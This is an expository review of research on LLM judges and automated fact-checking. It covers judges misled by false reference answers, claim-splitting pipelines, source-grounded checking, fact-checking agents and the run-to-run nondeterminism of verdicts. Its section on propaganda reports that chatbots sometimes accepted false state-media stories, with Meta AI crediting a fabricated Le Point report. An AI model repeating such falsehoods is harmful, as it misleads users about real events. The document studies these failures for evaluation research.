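Some carefully written questions still have several valid answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a reference with only one of those years would make the judge reject a correct answer. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA has faults of this sort, including questions where reputable sources disagree. The prompt in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) has a separate rule that the judge should also consult a supplied text when a question has several answers. This helps only if the text mentions the other answers.

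References also go out of date. Feng and colleagues found a question about the largest city in Ohio whose reference answer was still Cleveland. Exact matching and a judge that relied on the reference both rejected the correct answer, Columbus. The question came from EVOUNA, a collection of answers from five older systems, with human labels that record whether each answer agrees with the reference. After having annotators look up the facts for 400 of these answers, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. With references like these, a match is much stronger evidence that an answer is right than a mismatch is that it is wrong.

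A judge called FactForm first compares the candidate answer with the reference answers and normally accepts a match. If there is no match, it consults a short note based on Wikipedia. Another model call writes the note from the question alone, so the candidate answer cannot influence which facts the note contains. The judge records its findings in a fixed form, and a program turns the form into a score between 0 and 1.

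Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with a judge that saw only the references, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both. Correct answers lost an average of 0.082 points with FactForm and 0.198 with the reference-only judge. Wrong answers, which should score 0, received 0.073 with FactForm and 0.027 with the reference-only judge. FactForm therefore gave many correct answers credit they would otherwise have lost, but it also gave wrong answers more credit. For example, it accepted force 9 as the Beaufort number for a gale, although the reference was 8, because a loosely worded note classed both as gales.

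The reference-only judge was more accurate on answers that EVOUNA marks correct, and it cost about a quarter as much. FactForm no longer had a lower average error when Feng and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge and compared only the answers that every method had scored. Retrieving facts is worthwhile when the references are old or incomplete, but adds little when they are good.

### Thirteen judges and deliberately false references

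In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee and colleagues used reference answers that had never been correct, rather than outdated ones. They took 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (named people and things) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time.

The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one in two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person's name. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" for a question about Iceland whose reference was "volcanoes". GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the true answer and another giving the false one. Thirteen judges graded both sentences against the original and the swapped reference, using the SimpleQA prompt at temperature 0. A judge that follows the reference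 should accept whichever sentence matches it.

These are the results for random swaps on SciQ, in per cent. The last two columns break down the accuracy with a false reference.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | Rejected the true answer, as it should | Accepted the matching false answer, as it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 85.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 56.7 | 81.2 | 32.1 |
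| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 91.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 | 44.2 | 48.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6 | 56.5 | 87.5 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 | 57.2 | 96.2 | 18.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0 | 45.7 | 68.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 23.1 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 18.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3 | 58.3 | 24.0 | 92.7 |
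| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.7 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 94.4 |

(The last two figures for the larger reasoning model average 84.5, slightly below the 85.2 that Lee and colleagues report.)

GPT-4o's errors followed a clear pattern, although its 49.8% accuracy was close to chance. It usually rejected the true answer because it did not match the reference, and the false answer even though it did. In effect, it required an answer to be both true and a match. The small Qwen reasoning model usually accepted an answer that was either true or a match. It was only 3.6 points more accurate than the version without reasoning, but the two made almost entirely different mistakes.

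Accuracy fell less on other questions. With random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to 64.3% on FreshQA and 70.9% on PopQA, and fell by 37 points on NQ-Open. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, and GPT-4o scored 77.1% on SciQ with them. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset with either kind of swap.

Judges seem to lose accuracy when a false reference conflicts with their parametric knowledge. When Lee and colleagues picked questions that a judge got wrong and used its wrong answer as the false reference, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Judges were also more likely to go against the reference on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly, presumably because they had learned the stable facts more thoroughly in training.

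Telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason before answering increased the loss to 66.2 points, although reasoning reduced the loss when the false reference was plausible. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had rejected the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and both the false reference and the candidate were "Bing Russell". The judge marked the candidate incorrect because its reasoning gave Shere Khan as the answer.

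### Does a more capable judge follow the reference?

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not fix the fault, which they call a fundamental limitation of current judges. Their evidence supports this if capacity means model size. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, accuracy with false references fell from 57.2% to 45.7% to 35.1% as size increased. A larger model has more factual knowledge that can conflict with a reference.

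The conclusion is much harder to defend for capability in general. Reasoning raised Qwen-3-30B's accuracy from 49.3% to 85.2% without a change in size. GPT-5, the strongest judge, scored 95.3%, only 2.3 points below its result with true references, so the fault is hardly fundamental.

The cause of the difference is less certain. Comparing the two versions of Qwen-3-30B isolates the effect of reasoning fairly well, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. Reasoning was not enough for the 4B model, and asking GPT-4o to reason made it worse with random swaps. The results fit the idea that a judge needs both training in reasoning and enough general ability to separate whether an answer matches the reference from whether it is true, but two reasoning models from one family and a single GPT-5 are too few to establish this.

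### Following the reference or checking the facts

The experiment counts a judge's rejection of "Bing Russell" as an error. Most people would say the judge was right, since Bing Russell is not in *The Jungle Book*. Whether the judge failed depends on whether its job was to compare the answer with the reference or to check that the answer was true.

A judge that marks answers for a benchmark has the job of an examiner, which is to apply the same answer key to every candidate and leave corrections to the key to someone else. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume this role. It makes sense because a judge that disagrees with a reference may itself be out of date. If the reference correctly records something that happened after the judge's training, overruling it replaces a new fact with an old one.

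A fact-checker has to decide whether the claim is true, using the reference as only one piece of evidence. On the Ohio question, an examiner grading by the old key should reject "Columbus", but a fact-checker should accept it.

When the reference is false, every verdict that is right for an examiner is wrong for a fact-checker, so a model's accuracies in the two roles add up to 100%. GPT-4o scores 49.8% on SciQ as an examiner and 50.2% as a fact-checker, so requiring an answer to be both true and a match for the reference worked poorly in both roles. Qwen-2.5-72B scores 35.1% as an examiner and 64.9% as a fact-checker. GPT-5 scores 95.3% and 4.7%, but the second figure doesn't measure its ability to check facts, because its instructions were to grade against the reference.

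Some prompts ask the judge to grade against a reference but also let it overrule the reference from its own knowledge. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) includes a "World Knowledge Override" in its grading rules, to be used sparingly. The judge was 92% accurate on short answers in a test on 50 samples, so a judge with both roles can still be accurate when its references are mostly sound. But a verdict of only "correct" or "incorrect" does not show whether the judge followed the reference or overruled it.

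Asking separately whether an answer matches the reference and whether it is true solves this problem. FactForm's form has one entry for how the candidate compares with the references and another for whether the note supports it. For "Columbus", the form records a mismatch with the reference and support from the note, so whoever maintains the questions can see that the reference needs checking. FactForm uses the note only when the candidate and the reference differ, so a false answer that agrees with a false reference will pass unless the judge notices the error from its own knowledge.

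## Checking claims against documents and searched evidence

Most claims come without a reference answer. Someone checking a speech or a chatbot's reply has, at best, some relevant documents. The text being checked is often long, and a single paragraph may contain ten claims, only some of them true.

Automated checkers usually work in five steps. They split the text into single claims, then rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the Kelmouth Bridge". They find evidence for each claim, and a judge decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Finally, they combine the verdicts, often by reporting the share of claims that the evidence supports.

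Every step can introduce errors. Suppose a guidebook to the invented bridge reads: "The bridge was due to open in 1931, but a flood in 1930 damaged the piers. It opened three years late because of the repairs." A careless split drops "was due to" and produces the false claim that the bridge opened in 1931. Splitting the second sentence into "the bridge opened three years late" and "the bridge needed repairs" loses the word "because", so the guidebook passes the check even if a shortage of money caused the delay. When the checker turns "three years late" into a date, it may count from the flood and get 1933 instead of 1934. The search may find only old announcements, or pages about a different bridge. The judge may wrongly mark the claim about repairs as contradicted because the council minutes do not mention them.

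The last step, combining the verdicts on individual claims into a result for the whole text, has no good default. If the checker reports the share of claims that pass, a text with nine trivial true claims and one wrong opening date scores 90%. If it requires every claim to pass, small error rates add up. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims, independently of each other, will pass a text of twenty true claims only 54% of the time.

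Two early systems made this approach popular. FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) checked each claim against Wikipedia, and SAFE (Google DeepMind, 2024) had a model look up each claim with Google Search. *OpenFactCheck* (2024) lists five other systems from the same period and fits them into one framework with interchangeable parts.

No single system has replaced these two, but newer checkers have replaced many of their parts. Small specialised models can now decide whether a document supports a claim. MiniCheck, a 770-million-parameter model from 2024, matched GPT-4's accuracy on a standard test at about a four-hundredth of the cost. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a checker built around a 4-billion-parameter model that plans its own web searches, summarises the results and searches again where necessary. The checker reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a set of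 real-world claims, and beat earlier systems that used much larger models. The newest checkers are agents, which choose their own next step.

### Supported and true

A document can support a false claim, like the local history that gives the wrong opening date for the Kelmouth Bridge. This mattered in a case from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and asked chatbots about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One story was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers given medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine *Le Point*.

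*Le Point* had never published such a report. Someone had made a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. A judge that received those websites as its evidence would be right to call the story supported, even though it was false. More websites reposting the same video would not help, because they would all be repeating one source.

Claims can also be true without support. A Washington University in St. Louis study that NPR cites found that the sources given did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated. The rest lacked citations, and many may well have been correct.

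Sometimes it is enough to know whether a document supports a claim. A company checking its chatbot's description of the refund policy, for example, only needs to compare the reply with the policy document. Checking whether a claim is true also requires assessing where the documents came from. Chatbots sometimes assess sources without being asked. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from an audited count. But state-aligned sources appeared more often when Claude failed to reject a false story than when it rejected one, so weak sources may still have influenced the verdicts.

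### What the judge has to see

People often ask a judge to check an answer without giving it the documents that the answer came from. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example of an error that a judge can miss as a result. Someone asked what homeowners typically pay to add another storey. The AI system found three relevant passages but replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that was given only this careful, fluent reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

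Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, compared three judges with and without the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They tested the judges on LLM-AggreFact, a set of claims labeled by whether a document supports them, and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Guessing at random would score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing a judge the document was therefore a cheaper way to improve accuracy than paying for a more expensive judge.

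This result is nearly true by definition, though, because the labels record whether a document supports the claim, and a judge that cannot see the document has to guess from what it learned in training. That knowledge would help more if the labels recorded whether the claim was true.

The results on which evidence to supply, and how much, are less obvious. They are reported as recall (the share of real errors that a judge finds) and false alarms (cases where it flags text that contains no error).

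| Change to what the judge sees | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only the most relevant 11% of the source | Keeps 98% of the recall |
| True source placed among ten irrelevant documents | Recall falls by 2 to 5 points |
| A plausible but wrong document of the same length | False alarms per error-free answer rise from 12.4 to 20.9 |
| Numbered source sentences, with a citation required for each complaint | False alarms per error-free answer fall from 3.36 to 2.88 |

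Finding the right passage therefore matters much more than supplying a lot of text, and a wrong document can seriously mislead the judge. The first and third rows also show how much a judge depends on search. If it receives a convincing page about the wrong bridge, it is likely to object to a correct answer.

A correct reference answer can also mislead the judge. Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge a news article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding a good reference summary removed 82% of that gain. This is presumably because a summary leaves out most of the article, so a true detail can look invented when the judge compares it with the summary. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped.

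Poor verdicts do further harm when another model acts on them. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a system revised its answers after receiving complaints from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of instructions it followed fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the system to revise without giving it any complaints, the share rose to 87%. Revision also made answers worse on factual questions when the judge could not see the source.

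Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before running their experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 were right about the direction of the effect, but only 32 met the minimum effect size they had set. Their theory is therefore a poor guide to the size of an effect, and a developer with different documents should measure the effects again.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the checker does not always have to be a language model. A small entailment model, which only tests whether one text follows from another, detected 92.7% of the errors when they organised the claims and evidence into a graph for it. The language model detected 91.5% and raised about a third more false alarms. But the small model was barely better than chance on summaries, with a balanced accuracy of 0.522, because summaries rephrase their sources.

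### Judging in pieces

Splitting a text takes extra work and adds its own errors, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the verdicts. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues tested this in *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), using 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. They chose questions with paragraph-long answers and made five versions of each answer. The first was a faithful paraphrase, and each of the other four contained more false details than the one before. A good checker's scores should fall from each version to the next.

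All the checkers had the correct answer for comparison. The direct judges read the whole answer being checked and gave it one score. The pipelines split it into claims, checked each claim and calculated a score from the results. One pipeline, RAGAS, used GPT-4o-mini throughout, while the others used an open model to split the text and a small entailment model to check the claims. The table gives two correlations between version number and score, for which −1 is ideal. Pearson's measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, and Kendall's measures how closely they follow the right order.

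| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | Gemma 3 4B | −0.63 | −0.79 |
| Direct judge | Phi-4 14B | −0.74 | −0.81 |
| Direct judge | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Pipeline | Gemma 3 12B + entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Pipeline | Llama 3.3 70B + entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Pipeline (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

Llama 3.3 70B provides the fairest comparison because it was used both in the pipeline and as a direct judge. The pipeline did better on both measures, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. But all six direct judges were open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper, so they are weak evidence about today's far more capable judges.

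The test's design also favours pipelines, because a pipeline's score is roughly a count of correct details, and the versions of an answer differ in exactly that count. For the question "Who did the United States win its independence from?", the second version of the answer moves the Declaration of Independence to August 5, the third moves it to 1781, and the fourth calls Independence Day an unofficial event. All of these still name Britain, and only the fifth version gets the answer wrong, by naming Spain. A judge that gave the first four versions similar scores would do badly on this test, even though it would be right if its job were to decide whether the question was answered correctly.

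Pipelines also have a weakness that the test does not measure. Gharsallah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that adding empty sentences to a text raises its score from some entailment models, including MiniCheck. Direct judges were less susceptible to this.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger judges on a harder task in *Time to REFLECT*. They collected records of research agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. A language model planted one fault in each record or report and left the rest unchanged, and two people checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. This produced 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in the use of tools such as search, and 200 in reports. Fourteen judges scored the original and the faulty version separately. A fault counted as found if the judge gave the original a strictly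 higher score.

The table gives the percentage of faults that six of the judges found.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

The best judge found 54.5% of the tool-use faults and 47.5% of the report faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 30% of each kind, although it picked the correct answer in 96% of the JudgeBench pairs in the study by Norman and colleagues. The top three tool-use scores are too close to rank because, with 132 faults, the margin of error is more than 8 points.

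Ties count as misses, so a figure below 50% does not mean that a judge did worse than a coin toss. A judge that gives a long record 8 out of 10 will often give the same 8 to a version with one bad step. Qwen3-32B found none of the 140 reasoning faults. Guessing between the two versions would have found about half, so it must have given both the same score in nearly every case. The low figures therefore mostly show that a single overall score is too coarse to register one fault.

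The judges did much better when they scored individual steps or passages. With a rubric, meaning a list of qualities to score separately, GPT-5.4 improved from 37.1% to 55.7% on reasoning faults and from 38.0% to 55.3% on report faults. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 24.1% to 55.4% on reasoning faults and from 32.5% to 56.9% on report faults. Without the rubric, Gemini found only 23.2% of the report faults, even when it worked passage by passage. Part of the improvement may come from showing the judge the altered passage, so that it doesn't have to find it in a long report. In ordinary use, the judge would have to score every passage and would raise some false alarms on sound ones, which this measure does not count.

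Scoring the whole text worked better for a few kinds of fault, such as a report that drifts off its topic, where each passage may look fine on its own. The best results came from asking the judge to reason first and showing it both versions side by side, a comparison that isn't possible when there is only one report to check.

The share of faults that judges found also varied by type. GPT-5.4 found 90.9% of the structural faults in tool use, though judging from the percentages there were probably only 11 of these. No judge found more than 51.9% of groundedness faults, which concern whether the agent's steps have a basis in the evidence. Wang and colleagues identify checking evidence as a particular weakness, and it is the part of the task closest to deciding whether a claim is correct.

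### Claims that nobody has checked yet

When a fact-checker has already written about a claim, a model's main task is to find that article. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of fact-checks by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The best set-up's macro-F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.90. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and then averages across the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. With such a summary in the prompt, the judge's task is close to comparing an answer with a reference. No such summary exists for new claims, which spread while people wait for a check.

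Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built RealTiCheck to check recent claims. It searches the web for news about a claim, uses a language model to assess whether each piece of evidence supports it, and combines the results into a verdict of supported or not supported. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks, better than comparable earlier systems. Using only mainstream news improved the score by 5.9%, using only relevant documents improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

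The verdict depends on a threshold, the share of the evidence that must support the claim. Majority voting would set it at 50%, but Arya and colleagues found that this was often not the best choice. A lower threshold makes sense when many of the pages don't address the claim. If three of twelve articles confirm it and the other nine don't mention it, the claim may well be true. But counting articles works only if they are independent. The fake *Le Point* report would easily pass a low threshold if enough websites repeated it.

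To test RealTiCheck, Arya and colleagues hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. With a threshold of 75%, the fact-checkers agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts (a precision of 0.88). With a threshold of 25%, its F1 for supported claims was 0.83. The F1 reached 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of the system's apparent errors were on claims that professionals also disagreed about.

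An F1 of 0.83 for supported claims is less impressive if most claims are supported. If 70% of them were, a system that called every claim supported would have an F1 of 0.82. The precision of 0.88 is more informative, because that system's precision would be only 0.70. Neither figure measures how often RealTiCheck caught false claims, which is usually the purpose of checking. The fact-checkers judged claims on the evidence available at the time, so even perfect agreement with them would not guarantee that the verdicts were true.

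In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots with web access for the other kind of error, failing to reject a false story. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories that had appeared since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral ("did this happen?") and half assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots correctly rejected the false story about three quarters of the time. The scoring was strict, since an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI's reply about the soldiers in France failed because it didn't warn that there was no official confirmation until its sixth paragraph.

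Every story was false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The test therefore measures false acceptance but not false rejection. Its comparison with ordinary searching is still useful. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries above the search results challenged them less often.

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, was much less positive about chatbots. It asked several of them about fake content and false claims circulating online. Full Fact reports in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* that they made dozens of major errors, on subjects including wars and AI-generated images. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, so the chatbots sometimes missed or misused available evidence. The error rate can't be calculated from this count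 alone, and the count is compatible with NPR's result. For example, at a failure rate of one in four, 160 answers would contain 40 errors.

For a later Full Fact report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading models 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some models gave outdated figures as current, and several described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A checker that leaves out "in England" when it rewrites a claim would make the second mistake.

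*Manual fact-checking is over* (Caulfield, 2026) gives the most enthusiastic account. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, built a fact-checking agent and tuned it on a couple of hundred examples. He reports that it then worked through 82 new photos from X overnight, without help. One showed two children, supposedly Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez, buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The agent found an interview that placed Bieber and Gomez's first meeting around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the children, and found the publisher's announcement that this version would not reach North American stores until June 2005.

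Caulfield, who built the agent, calls many of its checks brilliant and expects every fact-checker to be supervising a process like this by mid-2027. He judged the results himself and did not score them against independent labels. The agent could not read SynthID, an invisible watermark in some AI-generated images, so Caulfield added that check by hand in a few cases.

The agent had advantages over the chatbots in Full Fact's test. Caulfield had tuned it for this one task, and it could spend far longer on each photo than a chatbot normally spends on a question. Its reports also link each finding to a source, so a person who doubts the verdict on the *San Andreas* photo can open the release announcement and check the date. Caulfield says the reports still need human validation.

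## Whether the same question gets the same verdict twice

Repeat agreement is how often a judge returns the same verdict when given an identical prompt. It is easy to measure because researchers can send the prompt several times and compare the verdicts without knowing the correct one. It matters to anyone who has lost a dispute and wonders whether a second run would have gone the other way.

The most obvious cause of disagreement between runs is sampling. If a model gives the two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but hosted models still vary. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* reports that when five of them were run ten times on eight tasks, with settings meant to make them deterministic, accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

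### How a busy server changes a verdict

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025), traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the steps. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

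A language model performs a huge number of sums for every token. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up each sum, which can slightly change the result. A verdict can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Engineers had often blamed processors that finish their share of the work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees, because a server gives identical output when it receives an identical set of requests, though no single user can control what the others send.

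The rounding differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose "correct" has a logit of 4.0001 and "incorrect" 4.0000. Leaving other tokens aside, their probabilities are 50.0025% and 49.9975%, and at temperature 0 the judge returns "correct". If a different order of addition lowers the first logit by 0.0002, the two percentages swap and the judge returns "incorrect". With sampling at temperature 1, the same change would alter the verdict only about once in 20,000 runs. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the logits would be 0.85 apart, too far for this rounding to change the verdict at temperature 0.

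When a model reasons before giving its verdict, two possible next words can be almost equally likely at any point, and which one it picks can change the verdict. In the invented Kelmouth Bridge case, it might write "Old newspapers report that the bridge" and find "opened" and "would" almost equally likely. One run continues "opened in 1931, which matches the claim" and ends in "correct", while another continues "would open in 1931, which is only a plan" and ends in "incorrect". The probability of the final verdict doesn't reveal the earlier near-tie.

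Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. At 1,000 tokens each, the replies came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference in wording does not always mean a different verdict.

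Judges in *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also changed their votes at temperature 0 when asked which of two replies was safer. The paper suggests that this may be harmless, since a near-tie can mean that the replies are about equally safe. But a factual question, such as whether the Kelmouth Bridge opened in 1931, has only one right answer, so a near-tie means that the judge cannot reliably identify it.

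Providers can also change the model itself. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, warn that a model name without a date may start to refer to a new version. Even a dated version can behave slightly differently when the provider changes its servers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) evaluated eight judges and found that upgrading to a newer version does not always improve reliability.

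Server noise can change a judge's answer to an identical request, and the change is easy to mistake for a model update. Zhu and Zhang sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, then sent the same requests again at least 24 hours later. Only 78 of the rankings matched. They first suspected an overnight change, but in a follow-up experiment, typical agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Across four providers, same-day agreement ranged from 74% to 88%.

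These figures are less alarming than they would be for single verdicts, because one swap anywhere in a ranking of ten counts as a mismatch. Many of the candidates were also nearly tied, which made swaps more likely. The judge's top choice was the same in 95 of the first 100 pairs.

### How often verdicts change

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how much three open models agreed with themselves when they repeated a factual task with two labels. The models judged whether each summary in the SummaC collection was consistent with its source document. In one example, the article describes a white humpback whale swimming off eastern Australia, but the summary claims that someone has captured it off the Western Isles. Each model judged the collection three times, with the same prompts and settings.

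The table shows Krippendorff's α between the three runs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, followed by balanced accuracy against human labels in per cent.

| Judge | α between runs | Single run | Majority of three | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

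If a judge uses its two labels about equally often, these values of α mean that two runs disagreed on roughly 34%, 19% and 11% of the summaries. Yet the accuracy of Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across runs, because the number of verdicts that became correct nearly equalled the number that became incorrect.

*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions whose answers are lists of facts, shows the same contrast on a larger scale. GPT-OSS-120B graded 9,045 answers from each of three models, and it graded every answer five times. Each model's average score stayed within 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10% to 14% of individual answers did not get the same score every time. Someone comparing the three models can ignore that variation, but it matters to a party in a dispute because the outcome may depend on one of those answers.

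In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. The flip rate, the share of runs that differ from the judge's most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of the questions had a flip rate above 20%. Knowledge questions stayed below 5%, while most of the inconsistency came from questions about coding, writing and reasoning.

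Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a second run. This estimate is too low because either run may give the unusual verdict. If every question had a flip rate of 13.6%, two runs would disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of the time. Flip rates vary between questions, which lowers the figure to roughly one in five. However, Yagubyan describes randomising the order of the two responses between runs, so position bias may have caused some of the flips.

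*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) tested whether setting the temperature to 0 makes scores stable. Five models scored a company chatbot's answers for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. The lower temperature removed almost all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and some of the variation in GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's, but made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Completeness scores varied most, presumably because completeness leaves the most room for interpretation.

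At temperature 1, Gemini sometimes scored the same answer 1 for accuracy in one run and 0 in another. Even perfectly stable accuracy scores would have meant little, because the judges often had no way to check the facts. The answers contained private company information, and the prompt gave the judges only the question and the answer.

Recent studies of grading report much lower repeat agreement, partly because they use finer scales. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), graders including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored each final project three times, as a percentage. The three scores were identical for only 12% of projects and differed by almost 4 points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the most consistent graders, with identical scores for 33% of projects, but only because it so often gave the maximum. These results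 do not show that the newest models judge plain facts inconsistently, because a change from 81 to 84 would alter a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" only if the cut-off lay between those scores.

Models that do not allow temperature 0 may grade less consistently. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), GPT-4.1 re-graded students' unchanged programming notebooks at temperature 0, and 65% of the students got the same total in every run. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, 13% did. The percentages suggest a class of only 23 students, and the models differed as well as the temperatures. But temperature probably explains much of the gap. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 for eleven essay judges and attributed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to sampling, depending on the judge.

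### What a majority vote can fix

A common remedy is to run the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose the judge has a probability p of being right about a particular claim, and the runs are independent. The probability that the majority of five is right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the probabilities of five, four and three right verdicts. They add up to 0.94 when p = 0.8. When p = 0.4, they add up to 0.32, so voting makes the judge less accurate than a single run. The table gives the results for other numbers of runs.

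| One run | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |

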